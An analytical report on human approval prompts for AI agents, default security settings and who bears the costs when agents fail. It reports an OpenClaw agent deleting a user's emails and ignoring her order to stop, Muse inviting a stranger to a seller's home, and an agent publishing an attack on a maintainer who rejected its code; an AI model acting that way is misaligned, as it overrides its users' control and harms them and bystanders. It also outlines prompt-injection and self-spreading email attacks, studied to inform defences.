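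People judge requests better when they know that this is their task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchases. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor report.csv, a harmless-looking file that it had filled with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

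The researchers gave four groups of 20 people different amounts of information:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

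Even with the short description, people were much more likely to approve a harmless request than a harmful one, so they weren't approving requests indiscriminately. If only 1 request in 100 had been harmful, their overall approval rate would have been about 91%, close to the 93% that Anthropic first reported. An approval rate that high can therefore occur even when people stop nearly half of the harmful requests.

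The prompt with the clearest information more than halved the share of harmful requests that people approved, but it doubled the time they spent. The researchers are less sure that arranging the facts was better than listing them, because the groups were small and the difference could be chance. Half the requests in the study were harmful, which is far more than people face in real life. A person who has seen 500 harmless prompts in a row has much less reason to spend 33 seconds on the next one.

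*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the study closest to ordinary consumer use. In it, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software each supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day that included an airport trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

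When the agent asked about every action, people approved an average of 40.3% of the seven actions they hadn't requested. Approval varied widely between actions. While 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, the average approval rate was 32%. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person offered $12 travel insurance might decide she wants it. It is harder to justify letting the agent read her bank transactions, which 35% approved.

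Yan also tested whether setting rules in advance would reduce the prompts. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but they blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every time. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. They also saved little time, taking 129 seconds instead of 142 when the time spent setting the rules is included. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized, but it provides no evidence that writing their own rules makes people stricter.

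People may also fail to notice a reason to be strict. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had turned against them. Only 8.6% noticed, although 75.3% had felt confident about spotting the risks of AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily found the mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that didn't, while remaining confident. In an earlier round of 12 interviews, people said they checked less when little was at stake or when the agent had been right before, and one described becoming "mindless" after learning that the agent "is doing a good job".

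If people can't read every prompt, software might answer some for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an agent should be able to share in various situations. From their answers, a model could predict a person's other choices with 85.1% accuracy, and a few past choices from each person improved its predictions considerably. That would remove many prompts, but the same people often granted too much access or too little, and a model that predicts their choices accurately will also reproduce their mistakes.

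### Security warnings before agents

Computer users were ignoring warnings long before agents arrived. Browsers warn people when a website's certificate, the file that proves its identity, has expired or doesn't match the site's address. In a 2009 study, Sunshine and colleagues surveyed more than 400 people and found that most ignored these warnings in a wide range of conditions. People saw the warnings repeatedly when nothing was wrong, which in effect trained them to click through. Psychologists call this habituation, and approval fatigue is a form of it.

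When Felt and colleagues studied Android users in 2012, only 17% paid attention to the list of permissions while installing an app. But the design of a warning makes a large difference. In 2013 Akhawe and Felt examined millions of real browser warnings and found that people clicked through 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only about a third of Firefox's, though both browsers were warning about the same kind of problem. Firefox made people click more times to continue, among other differences, so some of the gap came from making the unsafe choice more tedious.

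An agent's prompts can be harder to judge than these warnings because the right answer may depend on what the agent did earlier. A certificate warning concerns one website, but a user deciding whether an agent should send a file may need to know what the agent put in it ten minutes before.

### Herley's case for ignoring advice

The usual explanation for all this is that people are lazy or don't understand the danger. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that they are often right. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, compared what security advice costs everyone who follows it with what it saves the few who would otherwise become victims. If a fraction of users suffers harm *H* each year, and the advice lowers that fraction by Δ*p*, then it is worth following only if

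cost of the effort per user < Δ*p* × *H*.

If an attack hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim 10 hours to clear up, the average loss is 6 minutes per user a year, or just under one second a day. Security advice that takes each user more than a second a day to follow therefore uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack. Security experts tend to overlook this because they think about the worst case, while users usually experience no attack at all.

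Herley applied the rule to phishing, in which criminals build a fake website to steal passwords. He estimated American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. That is 2.6 minutes' pay at the minimum wage, so anyone who spent longer than that each year checking web addresses gave up time worth more than the average loss. Banks also refunded most victims, so users rarely bore even that loss themselves. Herley found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm.

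He complained that the people who write advice treat users' time as free, and each adds a little more until nobody can follow it all. He valued that time at $14.50 an hour, twice the American minimum wage, so a minute a day from every American online is worth $15.9 billion a year. He didn't claim that the advice was useless, since strong passwords are better than weak ones.

### Twenty-five hours a year

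The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts. Suppose a heavy user answers 50 prompts a day and spends five seconds on each. Both numbers are invented, though 50 is not extreme for a programmer. She spends 250 seconds a day on prompts, or about 25 hours a year. If a sandbox removes 84% of the prompts, she answers eight a day and spends about four hours a year.

Five seconds per prompt may be too low an estimate. People in Yan's study took about eight seconds per prompt, and those who saw the clearest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds. The table values people's time at $14.50 an hour, a figure taken from Herley.

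| Time per prompt | Cost per year, 50 prompts a day | Cost per year, 8 prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (invented) | 25 hours, $368 | 4 hours, $59 |
| 8 seconds (Yan) | 40 hours, $580 | 6 hours, $93 |
| 33 seconds (Hossain and colleagues) | 168 hours, $2,440 | 27 hours, $390 |

The benefit to her also has to be invented, because nobody has published reliable figures on how much consumers lose through agents. If she has a 2% chance each year of a mishap that costs her $500, her expected loss is $10. Prompts that caught every mishap would save her that $10 but take $368 worth of her time. Even the four hours a year needed to answer eight quick prompts a day would be worth more than $10. If she catches 45% of harmful requests, as people did with the short description, answering 50 quick prompts a day would be worthwhile only if her expected loss exceeded $800 a year. For eight a day,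 it would have to exceed about $130.

Some prompts are much more worth reading than others. The calculation above treats them all alike, and on that basis a person who stops reading is behaving sensibly. Reading a prompt takes five seconds of her time, which costs 2 cents. Suppose the agent is about to buy a $400 flight and there is a 1 in 200 chance that it has the wrong date. The expected loss is $2, so even if she would notice the mistake only half the time, reading the prompt is worth about 50 times what it costs. If the agent is instead about to open an airline's web page, and the chance of a $500 loss is one in a million, reading the prompt costs 40 times as much as it could be expected to save.

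Herley's argument gives good reason to ask people about payments, but not to prompt them often. Two payment prompts a day would take an hour a year. But a person who has learned to click through worthless prompts will probably click through the valuable one too, as Anthropic's testers did.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The $10 average loss leaves out rare disasters. If there is also a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that an attacker uses the agent to empty a $100,000 savings account, the expected loss rises by $50, five times the amount from all ordinary mishaps, and eight prompts a day look less absurd. Yet 1,999 out of 2,000 users would not experience such an attack that year. If they judge the risk from experience, as Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees did, they will put it at zero.

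Herley thought that users as a group understood their risks better than the experts did. For phishing, he could at least check this against an estimate of total losses. Neither users nor experts have such an estimate for agents yet. If most people can't tell when an attacker has turned their agent against them, as Li and colleagues found, their experience will make agents seem safer than they are. Their indifference is therefore poor evidence that the risk is small, though this doesn't show that they should read 50 prompts a day.

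A user who weighs only her own losses will take too little care, even if she calculates perfectly, because she leaves out harm to others, such as the leak of a friend's letters.

### Would people rather pay money?

Some people might rather pay for safety than spend hours on it. The best experiments on this are about connected devices, such as security cameras and smart televisions, because governments wanted to know whether security labels would affect what people bought.

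In 2020 Johnson and colleagues published an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between devices that differed in price, features and security label. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They were generally willing to pay the most for better features, but for two of the labels they would pay as much for security as for features. The purchases were hypothetical, so the results may overstate what people would pay for security with their own money.

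In 2023, Emami-Naeini and colleagues ran an experiment that gave 180 people a financial reason to say truthfully how much they would pay for a device. Participants were willing to pay a significant premium for better security and privacy. The improvement they valued least was a second login step after the password, mainly because it was a nuisance to use.

Other experiments found much less willingness to pay for privacy. In a 2012 study, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch let people buy a DVD from one of two online shops. One shop demanded more sensitive personal information but charged one euro less, and almost everyone bought there. When the prices were equal, people used both shops equally often. In 2017, Athey, Catalini and Tucker reported that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became more willing to hand over their friends' email addresses when offered a free pizza,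 whatever they had said about the importance of privacy.

The results can be reconciled because the label experiments made the difference in security prominent and easy to compare, whereas the DVD buyers had to notice it for themselves in the middle of a purchase. In an earlier shopping experiment, Tsai and colleagues found that when search results displayed a simple privacy rating, some people would pay more to buy from sites that protected their privacy.

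None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so applying their prices to agents would be risky. A buyer can compare two labelled cameras, but vendors publish so little about how well their containment works that an honest label for an agent would be hard to write. The user may also have to give up some usefulness in addition to money, and people's reactions to the second login step suggest that she would resent losing usefulness more. A good experiment would offer people versions of the same agent that really differ in price, how often they prompt the user and how many tasks they leave unfinished, and let people keep the version they chose.

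Anthropic used to charge Claude Code subscribers for the extra text its automatic reviewer processed. It dropped the charge in August 2026, when it announced that automatic review would become standard, removing a small financial reason for customers to avoid the check. This is a small sign that vendors think cost affects whether people use safety checks.

### OpenClaw as a field case

OpenClaw's owners arrange their own protection, so their choices are a rough test outside the laboratory. Some bought a separate computer for the agent, often a Mac mini, which is a substantial expense. But people also buy one for reasons other than isolation, so we can't tell from the sales how much anyone paid for safety. An agent that works day and night needs a machine that stays on, and some owners wanted a Mac so that the agent could use Apple's messaging service.

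A separate computer also protects less than an owner might expect. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to, so she had to run to her Mac mini to shut it down. She understood the risks better than most owners and ran the agent on a dedicated machine, but it still had access to her mail.

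Other owners left their installations where strangers could find them. Censys, a company that scans the public internet, counted 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations on January 31, 2026. Less than a week earlier, it had counted about 1,000. Its scanners looked for the page owners use to control the agent. A stranger who finds that page may still need an access token to get in. The count dates from the weeks when OpenClaw first became popular, so it doesn't show how many installations are exposed now.

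The best-known figure for malicious add-ons comes from another security company, Koi Security. In early February 2026 it examined all 2,857 add-ons then available on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue, and judged 341 malicious, or about 12%. It traced 335 of these to a single campaign, which told users to install a supposedly necessary program that stole their passwords and other data. The count doesn't show how many people installed the add-ons or lost anything by doing so.

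The Censys scan found 21,639 exposed installations, but it doesn't show why each one was exposed. Some owners may have decided that security wasn't worth the trouble. Others may have copied a setup guide without realising that it opened the page to the internet, or rented a server for an afternoon's experiment, connected nothing to it and forgotten about it. One person can also run several installations, so the figure isn't a count of people.

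An experiment could separate some of these reasons. Researchers could warn a random half of the owners they could reach, tell them how to close the page, and scan again a month later. If most of the warned owners closed it and few of the others did, the main problem was that owners hadn't known it was open. If the warning made little difference, the researchers could offer to close the page for them, which would show how many had been put off by the effort.

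## How far do default settings decide how safely agents are used?

People leave most settings unchanged, so the vendor's defaults largely determine which protections they have. How much those defaults reduce harm is harder to predict, because attackers adapt and users switch off protections that stop the agent from doing its job. Vendors of consumer agents have set strict defaults for purchases, but they are less clear about messages and about whether anyone can turn off the checks that run in the background.

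### Why people keep defaults

Changing a setting takes effort, even if it's only a few clicks, and the user first has to know the setting exists. People also tend to read a default as a recommendation. If the traveller's agent asks before every purchase, she may assume the company has a good reason for it. Removing a protection she already has also feels like giving something up, so she needs a better reason to remove it than she would have needed to decline it at the start.

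The best-known field evidence comes from pensions. In 2001 Madrian and Shea studied a large American company where new employees used to have to sign up for the retirement savings plan. From April 1998, the company enrolled them unless they declined. Of those hired in the year after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before. The default also kept many participants at a low rate of saving. About three-quarters of the participants hired under the new rule stayed at the default contribution of 3% of their pay, which few earlier employees had chosen.

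In 2019 Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 75%. Most of the studies found a positive effect, but several found no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The average may be too high, because journals prefer to publish positive results. Maier and colleagues argued in 2022 that this bias could explain the whole average effect in a broader collection of "nudges", which included defaults. The pension result is too large to dismiss in this way, but the average doesn't reliably predict the effect of any particular default.

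Defaults have much less effect on people who already know what they want. Bronchetti and colleagues reported in 2013 that a default putting part of a tax refund into savings bonds had no effect on low-income taxpayers, many of whom had already planned how to spend the money. The effect can also fade. Choi and colleagues calculated in 2024 that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income, partly because people withdraw the money when they change jobs. Like many of those taxpayers, someone who buys an agent to book her flights already has a plan. She'll probably accept the vendor's defaults for most settings, but not for one that stops the booking.

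### What happened when security defaults changed

Windows XP came with a firewall that blocks unrequested connections from the internet, but Microsoft originally left it off. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through such connections. A year later Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update that turned the firewall on. *USA Today* and the consultancy Avantgarde then left six computers connected to the internet for two weeks. Intruders took over an XP machine without the update within minutes, but never got into one that had it.

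That test was small, and the update also fixed many flaws in Windows, so the firewall doesn't explain the whole result. Attackers also put more effort into browsers and email attachments, which a firewall doesn't block. Firewall exceptions that let computers share files helped the Conficker worm infect millions of Windows computers in 2008.

Google has published a more direct measure of harm. In January 2018 one of its engineers disclosed that fewer than 10% of active accounts used two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, though Google had offered it free since 2011. In late 2021 Google began turning it on automatically. By February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people, and it reported that break-ins to their accounts had fallen by 50%. But Google chose accounts that were ready for the change and published no comparison group. If break-ins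 were also falling on other accounts, the default caused less of the drop. Google also didn't report how many people switched it off again.

Laws against universal default passwords have the weakest evidence. In 2016 the Mirai malware tried about 60 factory-set username and password combinations on cameras, routers and similar devices, and at its peak it controlled roughly 600,000 devices. Since January 2020, California has required manufacturers either to give each device its own password or to make the user set one before first use. Britain banned universal default passwords in April 2024. Both laws leave manufacturers to pay for the safer setting.

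These laws changed what companies may sell, but nobody seems to have shown that attacks fell as a result. Older devices stay in use for years, and most of the world's devices are outside California and Britain. Malware can also get in through software flaws, which a better password doesn't fix. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare infection rates for similar models sold before and after each law.

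### What agents do if the user changes nothing

Both large cloud agents ask the user to approve every purchase. Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check each time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. Muse needs a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

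Vendors explain the choices users can make better than they explain the default settings. OpenAI tells users in *Getting started with your dot* that they choose what a dot can do on its own. KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT's Dots Reach Plus and the UK* covers background research, and Digital Matters' *How to Set Up a ChatGPT Dot* (2026) covers sign-ins. For Muse, the fullest account is *How We Built Safety Into Muse* by Sheasha (2026), an engineer and vice-president at Meta. The table draws on these sources and the vendors' earlier accounts. All dates are in 2026.

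| | Dots | Muse | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Its own cloud computer (Dec. 4) | Its own virtual machine in the cloud (Sept. 8) | Code runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer (May) |
| Actions that need approval | Starting level unclear; background research can't send or change anything (Dec. 2) | Sending email, buying (Sept.) | Relies on a fixed boundary more than on prompts (May) |
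| Purchases | Security check every time (Nov. 13) | Separate approval every time (Nov. 24) | Unclear (May) |
| Logins | Can't use sign-ins from the user's own browser (Oct. 21) | User connects each service (Sept. 8) | User adds each connector (May) |
| Network | Browses the web from the cloud (Oct. 21) | Every outside connection passes the Sentinel (Sept. 8) | Approved addresses only (May) |
| Second check | Runs before a dot acts; unclear if the user can turn it off (Sept. 29) | Agent can't override it; unclear if the user can turn it off (Sept. 8) | Filter enforces file and network limits; unclear if the user can turn it off (May) |

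OpenClaw isn't in the table because its owner arranges the isolation, so two installations can start out with very different protection.

An agent can do harm without spending money. In one Facebook Marketplace sale, Meta's Muse gave out a seller's home address. The seller, Matt Robb, had a standing setting that let Muse reply to Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Muse used it to arrange for a buyer to collect a keyboard from his building in Toronto, but Robb had expected to approve any visit separately. Muse's reply suggested he was home when he was out, and the buyer left after about 20 minutes.

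While Meta was still investigating, Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse might have acted on permission it already had. If so, the setting worked as designed, but the design was flawed. The vendor required approval for spending money, so Muse would have needed Robb's approval to buy a $5 cable but not to invite a stranger to his home, which was the greater risk.

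Dots' Custom Rules are one way to cover such cases. A user writes a rule in ordinary language, for example that the dot may draft emails but must check with her before sending them. Digital Matters advises setting the rules before giving a dot its first real task, but Google's experience with two-step verification suggests that few owners are likely to do so. A written rule may also be only an instruction to the model, and the safety researcher whose OpenClaw deleted her mail had told it to confirm with her first.

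The separate check that OpenAI runs before dots act protects people who never write a rule, and it doesn't depend on a rule staying in the dot's memory. According to Sheasha, Muse can't override its equivalent check, the Sentinel. That doesn't settle whether an impatient user can switch the Sentinel off, which matters just as much if people treat it the way many programmers have treated approval prompts.

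### When people switch a safe default off

A safe default fails if it blocks the task people bought the product for. Microsoft had this problem in 2022, when it began blocking macros in Office files from the internet. Macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals had used them for years to infect computers, but companies also used them for ordinary work. Microsoft withdrew the default in July after complaints, then restored it later that month with clearer instructions. The security firm Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of other file types, such as disk images, rose by about 175%.

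If OpenAI turned on Lockdown Mode for everyone, the traveller would have to turn it off to book her flight. It might still be off a year after that one booking, for the same reasons that people keep default settings. Turning it back on takes effort, and she would have come to see an agent that books flights as normal.

When a default blocks a legitimate task, the user may turn it off for good, and even a small chance of this adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that each blocked task leads 5% of the people who still have the default on to turn it off. After 20 blocked tasks, 64% of users would have turned it off. If better design cut the number of blocked tasks to four, only 19% would have. A slightly weaker default that rarely interrupts anyone can therefore protect more people after a year than a strict one.

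A temporary exception avoids some of this loss. ChatGPT's approval cards for connected apps can offer "Allow once" as well as "Always allow", according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. "Allow once" lets the task go ahead and leaves the default in place, while "Always allow" saves the user from further prompts but covers actions she hasn't seen yet. Anthropic points out that a tool running on another company's servers can change at any time after the user approves it, so she may not have approved what it now does. KBY Technologies worries more about "permissions that grow quietly" than about a rogue assistant, because each connection looks harmless by itself.

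### Easy to change, costly to change, or fixed

A vendor can make a default easy, hard or impossible to change. ChatGPT's app permissions, as OpenAI described them in August 2026, before dots came out, include all three. A user can choose between being asked about everything, letting ChatGPT read without asking, and letting it also take low-risk actions. A fourth level, which allows all actions, isn't in the standard account-wide menu, so the user has to look for it under an individual app or account. ChatGPT never offers "Always allow" for actions that need extra safety review. OpenAI's page doesn't list the level that applies if the user chooses nothing.

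The ChatGPT desktop app also makes its looser settings harder to reach. In the standard mode, it can edit files in the current workspace but has to ask before using the internet, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide. Automatic review and full access each appear in the permissions menu only after the user enables that mode in the app's general settings. This takes about a minute, which is little trouble for a programmer who will use the mode every day but may deter someone who only wants to get rid of a prompt.

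The best kind of default depends on how many people have a good reason to change it and how much harm follows when others change it too. In an invented example, 10,000 users would switch off a protection if it were easy to do so. Switching it off is worth $50 a year to 2,000 of them and nothing to the other 8,000, and it adds a 1% chance of a loss each year for anyone who does it. If the vendor makes the protection harder to switch off, 1,500 of the 2,000 still do it, but only 1,000 of the 8,000 do. The table shows users' total yearly gain or loss compared with a fixed limit, leaving out the effort of making the change.

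| Type of default | Loss of $50 | Loss of $500 | Loss of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to change | +$95,000 | +$50,000 | −$400,000 |
| Costly to change | +$73,750 | +$62,500 | −$50,000 |
| Fixed limit | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the loss is $500, for example, the easy version gives the 2,000 users a total benefit of $100,000 and exposes all 10,000 people to an expected loss of $5 each, for a net gain of $50,000. The costly version gives a smaller total benefit, $75,000, but exposes only 2,500 people to the risk.

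An easily changed default suits small, reversible actions on which people's preferences differ, such as reading a calendar or comparing hotel prices. A default that is hard to change suits actions that are dangerous for most people but useful to some experts, such as letting an agent run code with open access to the internet. A fixed limit is best where the loss is large or permanent, or where the user can't judge the risk. Examples include OpenAI's rule that people must change passwords and transfer money themselves, and Cowork's virtual machine.

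The calculation leaves out losses to other people. Robb's permission also led to a wasted trip for the buyer, who had no say in Muse's settings. When much of the harm falls on others, a fixed limit is justified at a lower loss to the user than the table suggests.

If the user can change a setting, an attacker or the agent may be able to change it too. Outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file in a shared project. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the attacker's command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore such files until the user trusts the folder. Meta's problem is harder because Muse, in Sheasha's words, "builds its own tools, and edits itself". Meta therefore runs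 Muse in a closed compartment of the virtual machine and keeps the security services outside it. Even if Muse gains full control of its compartment, it has no administrator rights over the rest of the machine.

### Whose interests do defaults serve?

One objection to relying on defaults is that vendors choose them, and vendors want people to use their products more. Defaults can be worth a lot to companies. Evidence in the American antitrust case against Google showed that the company paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' browsers and phones. OpenAI has used a default to spread dots among organisations. At first, Enterprise workspaces had dots only if an administrator turned them on, but since November 18, 2026, they have been available unless the administrator opts out. Steele reports that OpenAI expects people to delegate more of their purchases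 over time, so the current check on every purchase may not last.

The risk of losing customers or being sued can deter a vendor from setting careless defaults, but mainly when customers can see the problem. Reputation clearly mattered in the case of Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024. Recall took regular screenshots so that people could search what they had done on their computers, and Microsoft planned to have it on by default. Security researchers objected loudly, and within weeks the company switched it to off by default and added stronger protection for the stored images. Anyone could see what Recall's default was and what might go wrong. A purchase without consent is just as visible, because it appears on a card statement, and that may be one reason both OpenAI and Meta are strict about purchases. But hardly any customer would notice if a vendor made the check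 that runs in the background a little more permissive to save computing or avoid interruptions.

Legal penalties can be large but slow. In 2009 Facebook changed its settings so that some information people had marked as private became public. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case, and in 2011 Facebook accepted an order restricting how it could handle privacy settings. In 2019, ten years after the change, it paid a $5 billion penalty for violating that order. European data protection law is more direct, since it requires that companies, by default, process only the personal data needed for each purpose. That limits what a vendor can collect, but it doesn't specify which of an agent's actions need approval.

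Regulators have begun to look at agents specifically. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, announced on December 2, 2026, that OpenAI had agreed to a monitoring scheme for dots. The office had made a nearly identical statement about Muse on November 24. The scheme is voluntary, and KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* calls it "lighter than it sounds".

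## Who else is harmed when an agent fails, and why does that reduce spending on safety?

An agent that fails can harm people who never chose to use it, such as the user's contacts, the shops it buys from and the volunteers who run the websites it visits. The user and the vendor usually don't pay for this harm, so they tend to ignore it when deciding how much protection to buy, and they buy too little. Economists have good models of why this happens, but the evidence on consumer agents consists of individual incidents, with no reliable totals. The best measurements come from an older problem, home computers that criminals took over and used against other people.

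### Who gets hurt

When the traveller connects her mailbox to an agent, she also exposes anything her friend, her sister or her doctor has written to her. The closest large incident involved business software. In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat tool that companies connect to their customer records, and used them to copy those companies' data. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found that the thieves had taken messages its customers had written to its support staff. The chat tool didn't misbehave, but a consumer agent connected to a mailbox holds the same kind of token.

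A hijacked agent can also email people from the traveller's own account, which makes the messages look trustworthy to her friends and to their agents. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed that a single message could make an AI email assistant leak data and pass the message on to other assistants, which then did the same. They used assistants they had set up themselves, so nobody lost anything.

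Some agents have harmed strangers even when no attacker was involved. The buyer whom Muse sent to Matt Robb's building in Toronto lost only the time the trip took. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular free charting library, had a worse experience in February 2026. He turned down a code change from an AI agent he had never installed. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character, and he had to defend his reputation.

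When an agent orders the wrong thing, the shop may have to pay for return shipping and staff time. Nobody seems to have published a count of disputes over such orders. Amazon's decision to block Muse suggests that it would rather lose some sales than deal with agents that don't identify themselves.

Websites also pay for the computers and bandwidth that automated visitors use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bandwidth for downloading images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots also accounted for at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Most of them were probably collecting material to train AI models rather than doing tasks for consumers, so the figures don't measure how much consumer agents add to a website's costs.

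### A protection worth buying that nobody buys

An example with invented numbers shows how these outside losses reduce spending. Suppose a form of containment costs the traveller $70 a year, including the value of her time and the agent's lost usefulness. It cuts expected losses by $100 a year, of which $50 would have fallen on her and $50 on other people. Society would gain $30 a year if she bought it, but she declines because she would give up $70 to save herself $50.

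Her decision and the best decision for everyone follow different rules:

she buys if cost < her own savings

society gains if cost < her own savings + other people's savings

Any protection whose cost falls between the two amounts, here $50 and $100, is worth having, but people don't buy it. She isn't being careless or miscalculating. She might pay the extra $20 out of concern for her friends, but the students gave up their friends' email addresses for a pizza, which suggests that vendors shouldn't count on this.

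Now suppose the vendor can build in the same protection for $30 per user, because it does the engineering once for everyone. The outcome depends on whether users can tell a protected agent from an unprotected one.

| Invented figures, per user per year | User buys it herself | Vendor builds it in, users can recognise it | Vendor builds it in, users can't recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $70 | $30 | $30 |
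| Losses avoided: user / others | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50 |
| Gain to society if someone provides it | $30 | $70 | $70 |
| Gain or loss to those deciding | User loses $20 | User and vendor share $20 | Vendor loses $30 |
| Does it happen? | No | Yes | No |

If users can recognise the protection, the vendor can spend $30 on it and charge $40 more for the safer agent. The vendor earns $10, the user comes out $10 ahead, and other people avoid $50 of losses without paying anything. If users can't recognise the protection, they won't pay extra for it, and a vendor that provides it has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Nobody then has a reason to provide the protection, even though it is just as valuable.

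Letting users recognise protection doesn't remove the externality. In this example, the vendor builds the protection only because the user's own $50 loss exceeds the $30 cost of building it. If $80 of the $100 loss fell on other people, she would pay at most $20, and the vendor wouldn't build the protection even if she understood it perfectly.

### When safety depends on several people

So far one person's protection has worked the same way whatever others do. Often it doesn't. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modelled systems whose safety depends on the efforts of several parties. In his notation, party *i* makes an effort *xᵢ*, which costs *cᵢ* per unit, and gains *vᵢ* if the system works. The efforts combine into an overall level of protection *F*, and the system works with probability *P*(*F*). Each party chooses its effort to maximise

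*P*(*F*) × *vᵢ* − *cᵢ* × *xᵢ*

Society would want to count everyone's gains and everyone's costs. How far the two differ depends on how the efforts combine:

| Case | Protection with two parties | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | *F* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ | OpenClaw owners check a shared catalogue for malicious add-ons |
| Weakest link | *F* = the smaller of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Relatives' agents can all open a folder of passport scans |
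| Best shot | *F* = the larger of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | The vendor and the bank both screen a payment for the same signs of fraud |

When safety depends on everyone's total effort, the party with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the work and everyone else free-rides. This example uses Varian's reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose one OpenClaw owner would lose $400 if a malicious add-on got through, and 100 other owners would lose $100 each. A malicious add-on is certain to get through if nobody checks, and each hour of checking by any owner halves the chance. An hour costs any owner $15. The first owner checks for four hours, because the fourth hour cuts her expected loss by $25 and a fifth would cut it by only $12.50. The others do nothing, since a fifth hour would save each of them only about $3.

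Stopping at four hours leaves a 1 in 16 chance of a bad add-on. The group would benefit from continuing to nine hours, which would lower the chance to 1 in 512. The five extra hours would cost $75 and save about $630 in expected losses. The group loses more from stopping early as more owners join, because the amount at stake grows while the first owner still stops at four hours. The wrong party may also end up doing the checking. The catalogue's operator could probably check an add-on more cheaply than any owner, but has less to lose from a bad one.

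When a group is only as safe as its weakest link, safety depends on whoever has the least reason to make an effort. If one brother's agent has no limits, the passport scans are exposed however careful his sisters are, so their extra care is wasted. When the relatives all have the same costs and the same amount at stake, they have no built-in reason to underspend. Better protection requires everyone to spend more and benefits everyone equally, so the amount that is best for each person is also best for the group. But if their costs differ, each additional relative makes it more likely that one of them will decide protection is not worth it.

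In the best-shot case, only the strongest protection matters. If the bank's check catches everything the vendor's check would, paying for both is wasteful, and each company would prefer the other to pay. Varian finds that, as with total effort, one party makes all the effort but makes too little, because it ignores what the others stand to lose.

The order in which people act can make the shortfall worse. When safety depends on the sum of everyone's effort, a party that moves first can do nothing and leave the work to whoever comes next. Varian shows that the system then ends up no safer than if everyone had chosen at once, and sometimes less safe. Vendors move first because they release an agent before its users decide what protection to add.

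### When other people's carelessness makes yours sensible

In the total-effort case, people take fewer precautions because others are careful. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes the opposite problem, in which people give up on precautions because others don't take them. Its main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its passengers' luggage for bombs. Screening is less valuable if other airlines don't do it, because a bomb can still arrive in a bag transferred from one of them.

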